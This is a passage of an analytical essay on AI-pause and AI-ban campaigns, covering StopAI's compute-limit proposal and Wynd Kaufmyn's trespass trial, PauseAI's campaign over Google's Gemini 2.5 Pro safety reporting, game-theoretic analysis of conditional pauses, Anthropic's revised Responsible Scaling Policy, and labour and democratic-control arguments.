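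- 10^25 operations: 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^13 per second) = 1.25 × 10^11 seconds, or about 4,000 years.

A limit equal to one month of Watson's computation would be about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, 200 million times the limit StopAI proposes. The comparison would be wrong even if the group had meant a limit on speed, because one teraFLOPS is an eightieth of Watson's speed.

A limit of 10^12 FLOP would allow little more than a common first exercise for students, training a network to read handwritten digits. Such a network might have 100,000 parameters and learn from 60,000 images. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training example, one pass through the images takes 6 × 10^5 × 6 × 10^4 = 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP. The student would reach the limit after about 28 passes, which is probably enough to finish the exercise. Practically every neural network in commercial use would be illegal, including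 those for speech recognition, translation and medical imaging. StopAI says it wants to leave room for "some innovation" in such specialised tools, but this limit would leave hardly any.

StopAI expects serious disruption, and first asks for a slow phase-out of systems above the lower limit so that infrastructure does not collapse. It then argues that collapse would be better than extinction, so a fast phase-out is better than a slow one. Legislators could not do both. The mistake about Watson also makes it doubtful that StopAI meant to set the limit this low. The argument for banning AGI does not depend on the figure, but a government that adopted the proposal as written would have to shut down a lot of harmless software.

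### Winning a ban through civil disobedience

StopAI hopes to win through mass protest. It relies on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's findings that movements which drew 3.5% of a population into active peaceful protest had a very high success rate against tyrannical governments, and that peaceful movements succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. StopAI applies these findings to its own campaign by calling the US government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI. That is a stretch, because toppling a ruler is different from persuading an elected government to destroy an industry and keep it from returning.

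The group also claims that a small number of people could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. If that is true, it probably does not need 12 million people. Its example is Just Stop Oil, a climate group that it credits with ending new oil and gas licences in the United Kingdom. But the Labour Party had promised to end them before it won the 2024 election, so it is hard to tell how much the blockades contributed.

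PauseAI hopes for a treaty, whereas StopAI planned to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. It thought they would also want to stop AGI, because they do not want it to kill them either. On StopAI's premises, the United States would lose nothing by stopping first, since it would gain nothing from building AGI. But humanity would be safe only if every other country capable of building AGI stopped too. The proposal offers little assurance that they would, beyond StopAI's faith in ordinary people and a plan to find contacts abroad.

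### New leaders and a broader message

StopAI's members elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as their new leader in the autumn of 2025. In November, KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) identified him as the interim leader and quoted him calling for "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore, who spoke to Goldman.

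Hall probably mentioned only superintelligence for brevity. If he meant to leave out AGI, he was asking for much less than the proposal, which would also ban AGI. Three months later, *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) described the goal as a permanent and binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence. Neither account mentions the compute limits or the agency, so it is unclear whether the new leaders still support them.

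Stop AI has changed its message more than its goal. Its slogan for a protest in July 2025 was "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" Hall has since argued that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, told Morgan that it now talks more about surveillance, autonomous weapons, job losses and the resources AI consumes, alongside extinction. The broader message may attract more supporters, but they won't necessarily want a permanent ban. Someone who objects to AI surveillance, for example, could be satisfied with a law against it.

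The group has also added to its reasons for nonviolence. In the proposal, it rejected violence mainly because violence "will not work". This was a fragile basis for people who believed everyone might soon die, because anyone who came to doubt the research on protest would lose their main reason to stay peaceful. At a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall in late 2025, after Kirchner's expulsion, members prayed for people who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred, which is a reason to refuse violence even if it would work.

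### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, StopAI members gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The offices were closed that day, according to KQED. Guido Reichstadter, another of the group's co-founders, locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, claiming a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat. He then sat in front of the door with others, including Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years.

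OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). When the protesters refused, the police cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner. All three admitted what they had done and wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause. In November 2025 their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a court quashed it in December. Kirchner had by then disappeared, and Kaufmyn became the first StopAI member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan,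 planned to use a necessity defence, though it was not yet certain the court would allow it.

Under California's standard jury instruction, a defendant who pleads necessity must show that each of these is more likely true than not:

- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she wanted to avoid.
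- She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
- A reasonable person in her position would have believed so too.
- She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Nobody seems to have doubted Kaufmyn's sincerity. In November 2025 she said that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, that left time to lobby, sue or protest lawfully, and the police had offered her a place to protest a few feet away. Locking the door of a closed office also seems unlikely to prevent extinction, except by attracting attention.

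A sincere belief that an action is legal can also matter. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, an appeal court rejected an activist's necessity defence but held that he should have been allowed to argue a mistake of law. If he honestly believed that necessity made his conduct legal, he might have lacked the specific intent that some crimes require. One of those crimes was trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn was also charged with. The activist in the appeal had consulted a law professor and a former prosecutor beforehand, which supported his claim of good faith.

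Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn. He argued that the development of increasingly capable AI should be subject to rigorous safety guarantees, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. His argument roughly supports StopAI's moral rule, but not its claim that nobody could ever meet that rule. Requiring guarantees would still allow development that meets them, so on this point Russell was closer to PauseAI than to StopAI.

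The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. IBTimes UK reports that the jury rejected her argument of necessity. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who supports her, said the same in a statement that NDTV quoted.

The jurors had to decide whether the extinction threat excused a blockade, although StopAI had said that the trial would be the first to ask "a jury of normal people" about the threat itself. They could reject the defence if they found any one of its elements unproven. A juror could therefore have agreed with StopAI that nobody will ever prove AGI safe and that nobody should build it, but still have voted to convict because Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives. An acquittal would not have shown that AGI can never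 be proved safe, either. The verdict is better evidence about the group's tactics. Kaufmyn was surprised to lose after Russell's testimony, which suggests that she had expected the danger itself to persuade the jury that the blockade was justified.

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins instead said the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her point concerns how people may protest, and someone who wants a permanent ban could agree with it, as PauseAI's rule against law-breaking shows.

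The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues, though press accounts in August still listed that count.

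Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August 2026. Reichstadter had already been held in the same county's jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI, but several news outlets described Kaufmyn as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she warned that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone. She also condemned AI's use in war and surveillance and accused AI companies' leaders of knowing the risk and not caring. She did not mention the group's premise that AGI cannot be proven safe, on which its written case for a permanent ban depends.

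Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had begun protesting at City Hall before the court ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. She told Gazetteer SF that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies", and she hoped to win over the city's Board of Supervisors, starting with its president, Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance. Lobbying the board is legal, but the board cannot ban AGI nationally or worldwide.

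## The case that companies will not apply precautions

Kaufmyn accuses the leaders of AI companies of knowing the risk and not caring, a charge that is hard to test because it is about their motives. Other campaigners have given stronger arguments for the adoption gap. PauseAI's British branch compared what Google had promised with what it did. Hunger strikers, and later the group Stop the AI Race, pointed to competition, which could keep a company from stopping even if its leaders cared a great deal.

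### What Google promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The summit took place on 21 and 22 May, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), although TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, date it to February 2024.

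The commitments are voluntary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs, and PauseAI based its case on two of them:

- Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models, including before they deploy them. They should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers or their home governments.
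- Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing those risks.

Neither paragraph sets a deadline for publishing anything about a particular model. Paragraph VII commits companies to being transparent with the public about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies.

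Under paragraph IV the companies also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. No company made this promise conditional on what its rivals did. But the companies had yet to define the thresholds, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover competitors that had not joined.

At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given it the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

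### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Developers usually describe the safety tests of a new model in a document called a model card or system card. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives this timeline:

- 25 March: Anyone can use the model for free. Google has published nothing about safety testing.
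- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini explains that there is no model card because the release is "experimental".
- 9 April: Google does not answer when Fortune asks whether the UK AI Security Institute (the British testing body, under its new name) took part in the testing. A spokesperson says that the model did undergo testing before release.
- 16 April: Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release. It does not mention outside testing.
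- 28 April: Google adds a reference to "third party external testers" but does not name them.

More technical reports had come out by June, and none of them named the testers either. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because according to TIME, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before the head of product, Tulsee Doshi, described such releases as limited trials to collect feedback. Google had also promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art, and Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell under that promise.

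PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* made modest demands. It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for its safety reports, and state for each release which governments and independent testers examined the model and when. The day's message was "Stick to your commitments", though PauseAI described a moratorium as its "ultimate goal".

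On 29 August the British branch published an open letter with the same three requests. The branch's members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, and 60 parliamentarians did, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called Google's delay a "failure to honour" its commitments. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and another signatory, asked people to imagine a carmaker that released a vehicle so the public could report when the brakes failed.

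Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But it said it had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

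PauseAI's strongest case concerns paragraph VIII. Because the paragraph includes the words "if at all", Google could have answered that no government was involved, but it gave no answer for five months. Google can reply that the paragraph sets no deadline and that it did eventually explain. It gave that explanation to a magazine that was about to report a complaint by 60 politicians, which suggests that the campaign had some effect.

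The charge under paragraph I is weaker, and PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of it. The late report does not prove that testing was late, since Google says it tested the model internally before release and the campaign produced no evidence that it hadn't. Google also committed to outside evaluation only "as appropriate". Still, its admission about the UK institute counts against the company, because nothing the institute found could have influenced the decision to release the model.

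Some critics in the AI safety community objected to the letter for other reasons. They argued that a release-day deadline would make evaluators rush, and that most of the risk comes from companies using models internally before release. These are sensible points about what a good rule would be, but they do little to excuse Google. It could have promised a report within two months of release, but instead it signed a text that most people would read as promising a report in time to be useful.

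A more common objection was that Meta and xAI had done worse. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August. According to Nolan, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, answered that the group was worried about the other companies too and had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. British politicians have more influence over a company in London than over one in California. Campaigners also argued that Google had a good reputation to lose, whereas few people expected much of Meta or xAI.

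The objection is fair to Google, but it supports PauseAI's larger claim. If one of the more careful companies treats a promise this loosely and others do worse, voluntary promises are a weak safeguard. PauseAI's case would be weaker if Google were the only offender, because better management at Google might then fix the problem.

No one has traced much, if any, harm to the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's own tests found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and PauseAI agrees that the models of the time could not cause mass destruction. PauseAI argues that a company that breaks its word when the risk is low will be harder to hold to account when the risk is existential. A company that breaks a promise when little is at stake may still keep one when the danger is greater, but that promise would also be harder to keep. Publishing a report on time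 takes some staff hours and perhaps a few weeks' delay, while stopping development could lose a company its place in the market.

### From hunger strikes to a conditional promise

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's London office, where Sheremet joined him. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commit to a halt if the other major laboratories also halted.

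Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race around the same idea. At its first march, on 21 March 2026, dozens of protesters went from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). A second march, on 11 July, drew a crowd in the low hundreds, according to Sloan. The group asks the head of each laboratory to promise to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". The organisers were not asking for an immediate or indefinite shutdown, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’*. Before the July march, Trazzi specified that the condition includes China.

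PauseAI UK made a similar demand when it marched through London with Pull the Plug in February 2026, asking the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause. According to PauseAI (2026), Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle.

### Why each company may race although both would rather stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, companies A and B must each decide whether to halt or race. The numbers are invented scores for how good each outcome is for the company, where higher is better.

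| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B halts (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both halted.

Reichstadter was in effect asking Anthropic to accept the payoff of 0. Trazzi's demand avoids that, since a company that makes the conditional promise never has to halt while its rivals race. But the promise does not remove the temptation to race. If A believes that B will halt with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from halting and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from racing, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B.

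That changes if rivals can catch a cheat. Suppose A and B agree to halt for 12 months, the scores are per month, and B starts racing again as soon as it discovers that A is cheating. A gets 12 × 3 = 36 if it keeps the agreement. If it cheats from the start and B notices after *k* months, A gets 4*k* + (12 − *k*) = 3*k* + 12, which is more than 36 only if *k* is more than eight. With these numbers, quarterly inspections would be enough. They would have to be more frequent if a secret lead of a few months gave A a lasting advantage, as many people in the industry fear. This is why the word "credibly" matters so much in the demand. The organisers of the March rally wanted independent auditors to check compliance.

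The danger of AI can also change the payoffs. Suppose A's leaders think that a company racing alone would probably lose control of what it built, so that racing alone is worth only 2 to them instead of 4. A now does best to halt if its rival halts and to race if its rival races. It can expect 3*p* from halting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from racing, so it should halt if *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Public commitments could be very useful here, because each company will halt if it is confident enough that the other will.

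Which game the companies are playing depends on what their leaders believe. David Krueger, who has spoken at Trazzi's marches, told Canadian parliamentarians that the leaders are "desperate", a few years from building something that scares them and hoping that someone will defuse the race (transcript on openparliament.ca). If he is right, the assurance game is the more accurate description. Other leaders may be less frightened or more ambitious. A company that is behind may not prefer a joint halt to the race, since a halt would leave its rivals ahead, and in that case no conditional promise would persuade it to stop.

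One such company would prevent the pause, because the demand requires every major laboratory to join. If there were six major laboratories and each had an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all six would join would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. The decisions would not be independent, since each company that commits puts pressure on the others, and Trazzi is counting on that pressure. A company that promises to pause also gives up nothing until its last rival has promised too. This makes the promise easy to ask for, but it also means that a company could make it without intending to keep it.

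By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had publicly made the same argument by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The companies want a neutral, government-backed system that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026).

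The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. Some critics suspect that big companies support safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop."

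Sinofsky has a point, and the companies did briefly stop some of their training in 2026 without waiting for anyone. Competition makes a long halt difficult but not impossible, and a leader who sincerely expected a catastrophe might accept the losses. But his objection overlooks that if the others carried on, the company that halted would lose its lead and the dangerous system would still arrive, perhaps a little later. Catalini's objection is harder to answer. Trazzi's demand takes account of it by including China, but this makes the pause depend on a government and companies that his marches cannot influence.

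### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to halt without waiting for other companies to do the same. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. PC Gamer quotes the original text, in which the company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

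Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
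- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when activists most expect a company to cut corners. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to accept the 0 in the table. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it always had that freedom, and the clarification does not commit it to pausing.

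Anthropic mainly blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a stronger argument than a complaint about lost profits because, if it is right, a lone pause could make the world less safe. It holds only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place and its pause would not persuade anyone else to stop. The second condition is uncertain. A leading company that halted because it thought its own model was too dangerous would send governments an unusually costly signal, but its rivals might simply take its customers.

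In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements by itself. The research organisation RAND says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

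The trouble with thresholds reflects the knowledge gap more than the adoption gap, because even a company with the best intentions would have had it. Defenders of the change add that a strict pledge can distort a company's judgement. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, everyone at the company has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

Some of Anthropic's record is also evidence against the claim that companies will not apply precautions. To comply with its old policy, it developed filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and in May 2025 it activated the safeguards of its third safety level. It says it did this alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. So companies do apply precautions, at least when the cost is reasonable. The activists' premise is more convincing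 if it is limited to precautions that would make a company lose its position in the race, and pausing would set a company back the most.

Anthropic gave up the pledge even though it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". One can see this as honesty, since the company had warned in advance that it would not pause alone, or as proof that such pledges last only until someone at the company works out what it would lose by keeping them.

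In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old text as a commitment to pause, and people can hardly rely on a commitment that a company may delete when it becomes inconvenient to keep.

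The change is also hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. The signatories agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, with no exception for close races. But they reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic has explained itself at length. It may therefore have complied with the wording of the commitments while giving up the unilateral restraint that paragraph IV seemed to promise.

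Less than four weeks after the change, Stop the AI Race began its first march outside Anthropic's headquarters. The organisers accepted Anthropic's reasoning that slowing down requires coordination. They recalled that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at Davos that he would agree to a pause with Hassabis "right now" if coordination were possible. If Anthropic objects only to stopping alone, it should be willing to promise to stop alongside the others.

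On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Sloan quotes its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, as writing that if there were systems to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Trazzi was not satisfied, because a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to it.

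He is right about the wording, because a prediction about one's own behaviour is easier to abandon than a promise. But the activists have just watched Anthropic abandon a promise, so it is fair to ask how far another could be trusted. A conditional pledge might be more reliable than the old one because it would be easier to keep. The old pledge could have required Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, whereas a conditional one would take effect only when they had stopped as well.

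### Why demand a halt instead of enforcement

Unlike a halt, enforcing the known precautions would preserve the benefits of new models. Yet nearly all of these campaigners ultimately want a halt.

PauseAI UK comes closest to asking for enforcement first. Its campaign against Google demanded only that the company keep promises it had already made, and Miller told TIME that "real regulation" should replace company pledges because "voluntary commitments are just not working". The group wants a halt eventually because of the knowledge gap. At the London march in 2026, Miller called a pause "the only sensible option" if the leading companies have no way of making their systems safe. Testing and reporting can reveal a danger but can't remove it, so even a perfect model card on 25 March would have brought Google no closer to controlling a superintelligence.

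Enforcing companies' commitments could also halt some AI development. If governments made paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments binding, a company that could not contain a model's risks would have to stop developing it, which would be a conditional pause for one company at a time. The Seoul text lets work continue until a company finds that it has reached a threshold, whereas PauseAI's proposal would stop work above a certain size until someone has shown that it is safe. Anthropic's difficulty with its own thresholds is a good argument for PauseAI's version, because a rule that applies only once the danger is proven may apply too late.

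A halt may also be easier to check than precautions. PauseAI proposes counting chips and measuring electricity, which is much easier than judging whether a company has tested its model well. Anthropic itself warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. When competitors don't trust each other, a crude rule may hold better than a subtle one because outsiders can verify it.

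Campaigners have also seen how slowly governments move to enforce precautions. Peter Kyle, who became the British technology secretary in 2024, said during that year's election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay close to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. A year later PauseAI complained that there had been no new legislation, "not even a consultation". California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their safety frameworks, as Anthropic points out. But a duty to publish a framework does not determine what developers promise in it, and Anthropic published its weaker framework openly.

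StopAI has little reason to ask for enforced precautions first, since it believes no precaution would be enough. Stop the AI Race asks companies to promise a conditional pause first and leaves enforcement for later. "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it, Trazzi told Campbell. PauseAI UK similarly presents the chief executives' support for a pause as a first step towards binding international regulation. A public promise gives campaigners something to hold the companies to and weakens the companies' case against a law that would require the same thing. Anthropic has made part of this argument itself, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

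Trazzi turned to public authorities sooner than his original plan suggested. Later in 2026, after Amodei and Altman had both called for government help in pacing AI development and federal officials had not responded, Trazzi called a march to San Francisco's City Hall. He wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Even if the city had the power to do this, its order would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters there, but Google DeepMind in London and the Chinese laboratories could continue their work.

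## Jobs, consent and democratic control as further grounds

If researchers solved alignment and every AI company applied the solution along with every other known precaution, most of the case for a halt that PauseAI, StopAI and Trazzi have made would no longer apply. But an aligned AI does what its developers or users intend, and activists also object to some of those intentions. An employer could still use it to replace staff, and a dictator could use it to watch a whole country.

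| Group | What would remain of its demand |
|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause until AI is under democratic control |
| PauseAI US | Very little, since Elmore wants a pause until AGI is safe |
| StopAI | Its demands about present harms, and perhaps a ban on AGI to protect work and purpose |
| Stop the AI Race | Very little, since there would be no dangerous race to stop |
| Pull the Plug | All of it |

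### Objections to AI that is safe

Solving alignment would probably make the threat to jobs worse, because employers would have less reason to keep people on if they could trust the AI. Kirchner argued in 2024 that people would lose the meaning they find in work, and StopAI also mentions lost jobs and damage to democracy in its proposal to governments. A government could make up lost wages by taxing the companies that own the AI, but replacing a sense of purpose would be harder, although plenty of people seem to find one in retirement.

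These harms depend on how people use AI, so governments could restrict some uses, for example by requiring schools to employ human teachers, without restricting development. Such rules would not help against an AI that had escaped control. But competition also weakens rules on use, since a firm that keeps its staff may lose business to a foreign firm that replaces its staff with AI. Anyone who expects competition to defeat these rules has a reason to want labour-replacing AI stopped before it is built.

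*We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, argues for a permanent ban. Its writer long recommended that governments "build a pause button", but now considers replacing human labour with machines objectionable in itself. The writer also asks what it would mean to align such machines in a world ruled by despots. This argument does not depend on StopAI's premise that nobody can ever prove AGI safe. It depends instead on the premise that people would be worse off if machines did their work, which many people who dislike their jobs would dispute.

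PauseAI's requirement of democratic control is meant to guard against despots. The group considers even a safe superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country, so its pause would continue after alignment was solved. The requirement fits awkwardly with the treaty PauseAI wants. The group calls China's participation crucial, but China is not a democracy, and an agency that answered to the member governments would be international without being fully democratic.

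Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence, debate it and vote. Climate and economic campaigners have often asked for such assemblies but have rarely made much headway, according to Transformer. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the principle behind the demand: decisions that bind everyone must be made "with everyone in the room". It complains that one side, not the public, has turned up organised at every stage in London, Brussels and Washington.

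This principle supports a vote more than a halt. An assembly might hear the evidence and let the companies carry on, and Pull the Plug would still have got what it asked for. The principle could justify a halt until the assembly decides, much as a judge may stop a demolition until she has heard the case. But judges do that because nobody can undo a demolition, so the argument is strongest for AI that would change society irreversibly. An assembly in Britain also could not bind laboratories in California.

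### The London march of February 2026

Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. Its first big event was the march with PauseAI on 28 February. Transformer reports an estimated 300 people at the march's peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. The marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, then discussed their fears in small groups, where the organisers welcomed disagreement.

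The marchers had very different complaints. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Many mentioned the water that data centres use. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models were anywhere near catastrophic, but still feared being turned into paperclips, as in Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI built to make them.

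Fournes told the crowd that people with many different concerns had all concluded "slow down", and that this was a reason to listen. Agreement is good evidence when people have independently judged the same question, but these people had judged different ones. If the illustrators are right that AI companies copy their work, that is not evidence about whether AI will escape control. The agreement does show that a slowdown could please many kinds of voter, which is useful to a campaign, though the illustrators might be just as pleased with payment for their pictures.

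### Freeze AI Now

A nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised a much larger coalition in the United States that autumn. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions launched the nonprofit in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable promises to win "a say" for ordinary Americans in how and where AI is used, "a stake" in an economy that works for everyone, and "a slowdown" that prevents AI systems posing existential risks. Of these aims, only the slowdown depends on alignment being unsolved or precautions being unapplied.

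Irreplaceable asked people to sign a demand called Freeze AI Now and to walk out of work or class on 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. PauseAI and StopAI are not on the list.

The Irreplaceable campaign gives two sets of reasons. For the risk of extinction, it relies mostly on quotations from insiders, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who personally puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In its own words, it accuses the companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities, and says its supporters will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profit. People can support the campaign for these reasons without any opinion on alignment,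 as a nurse might if she signed to protect her job.

What would end the freeze depends on who is describing it:

- In Colorado, demonstrators wanted a freeze until regulations give the public a say in how AI is used, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.
- In Boston, organisers wanted one until there are stronger safety measures and public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).
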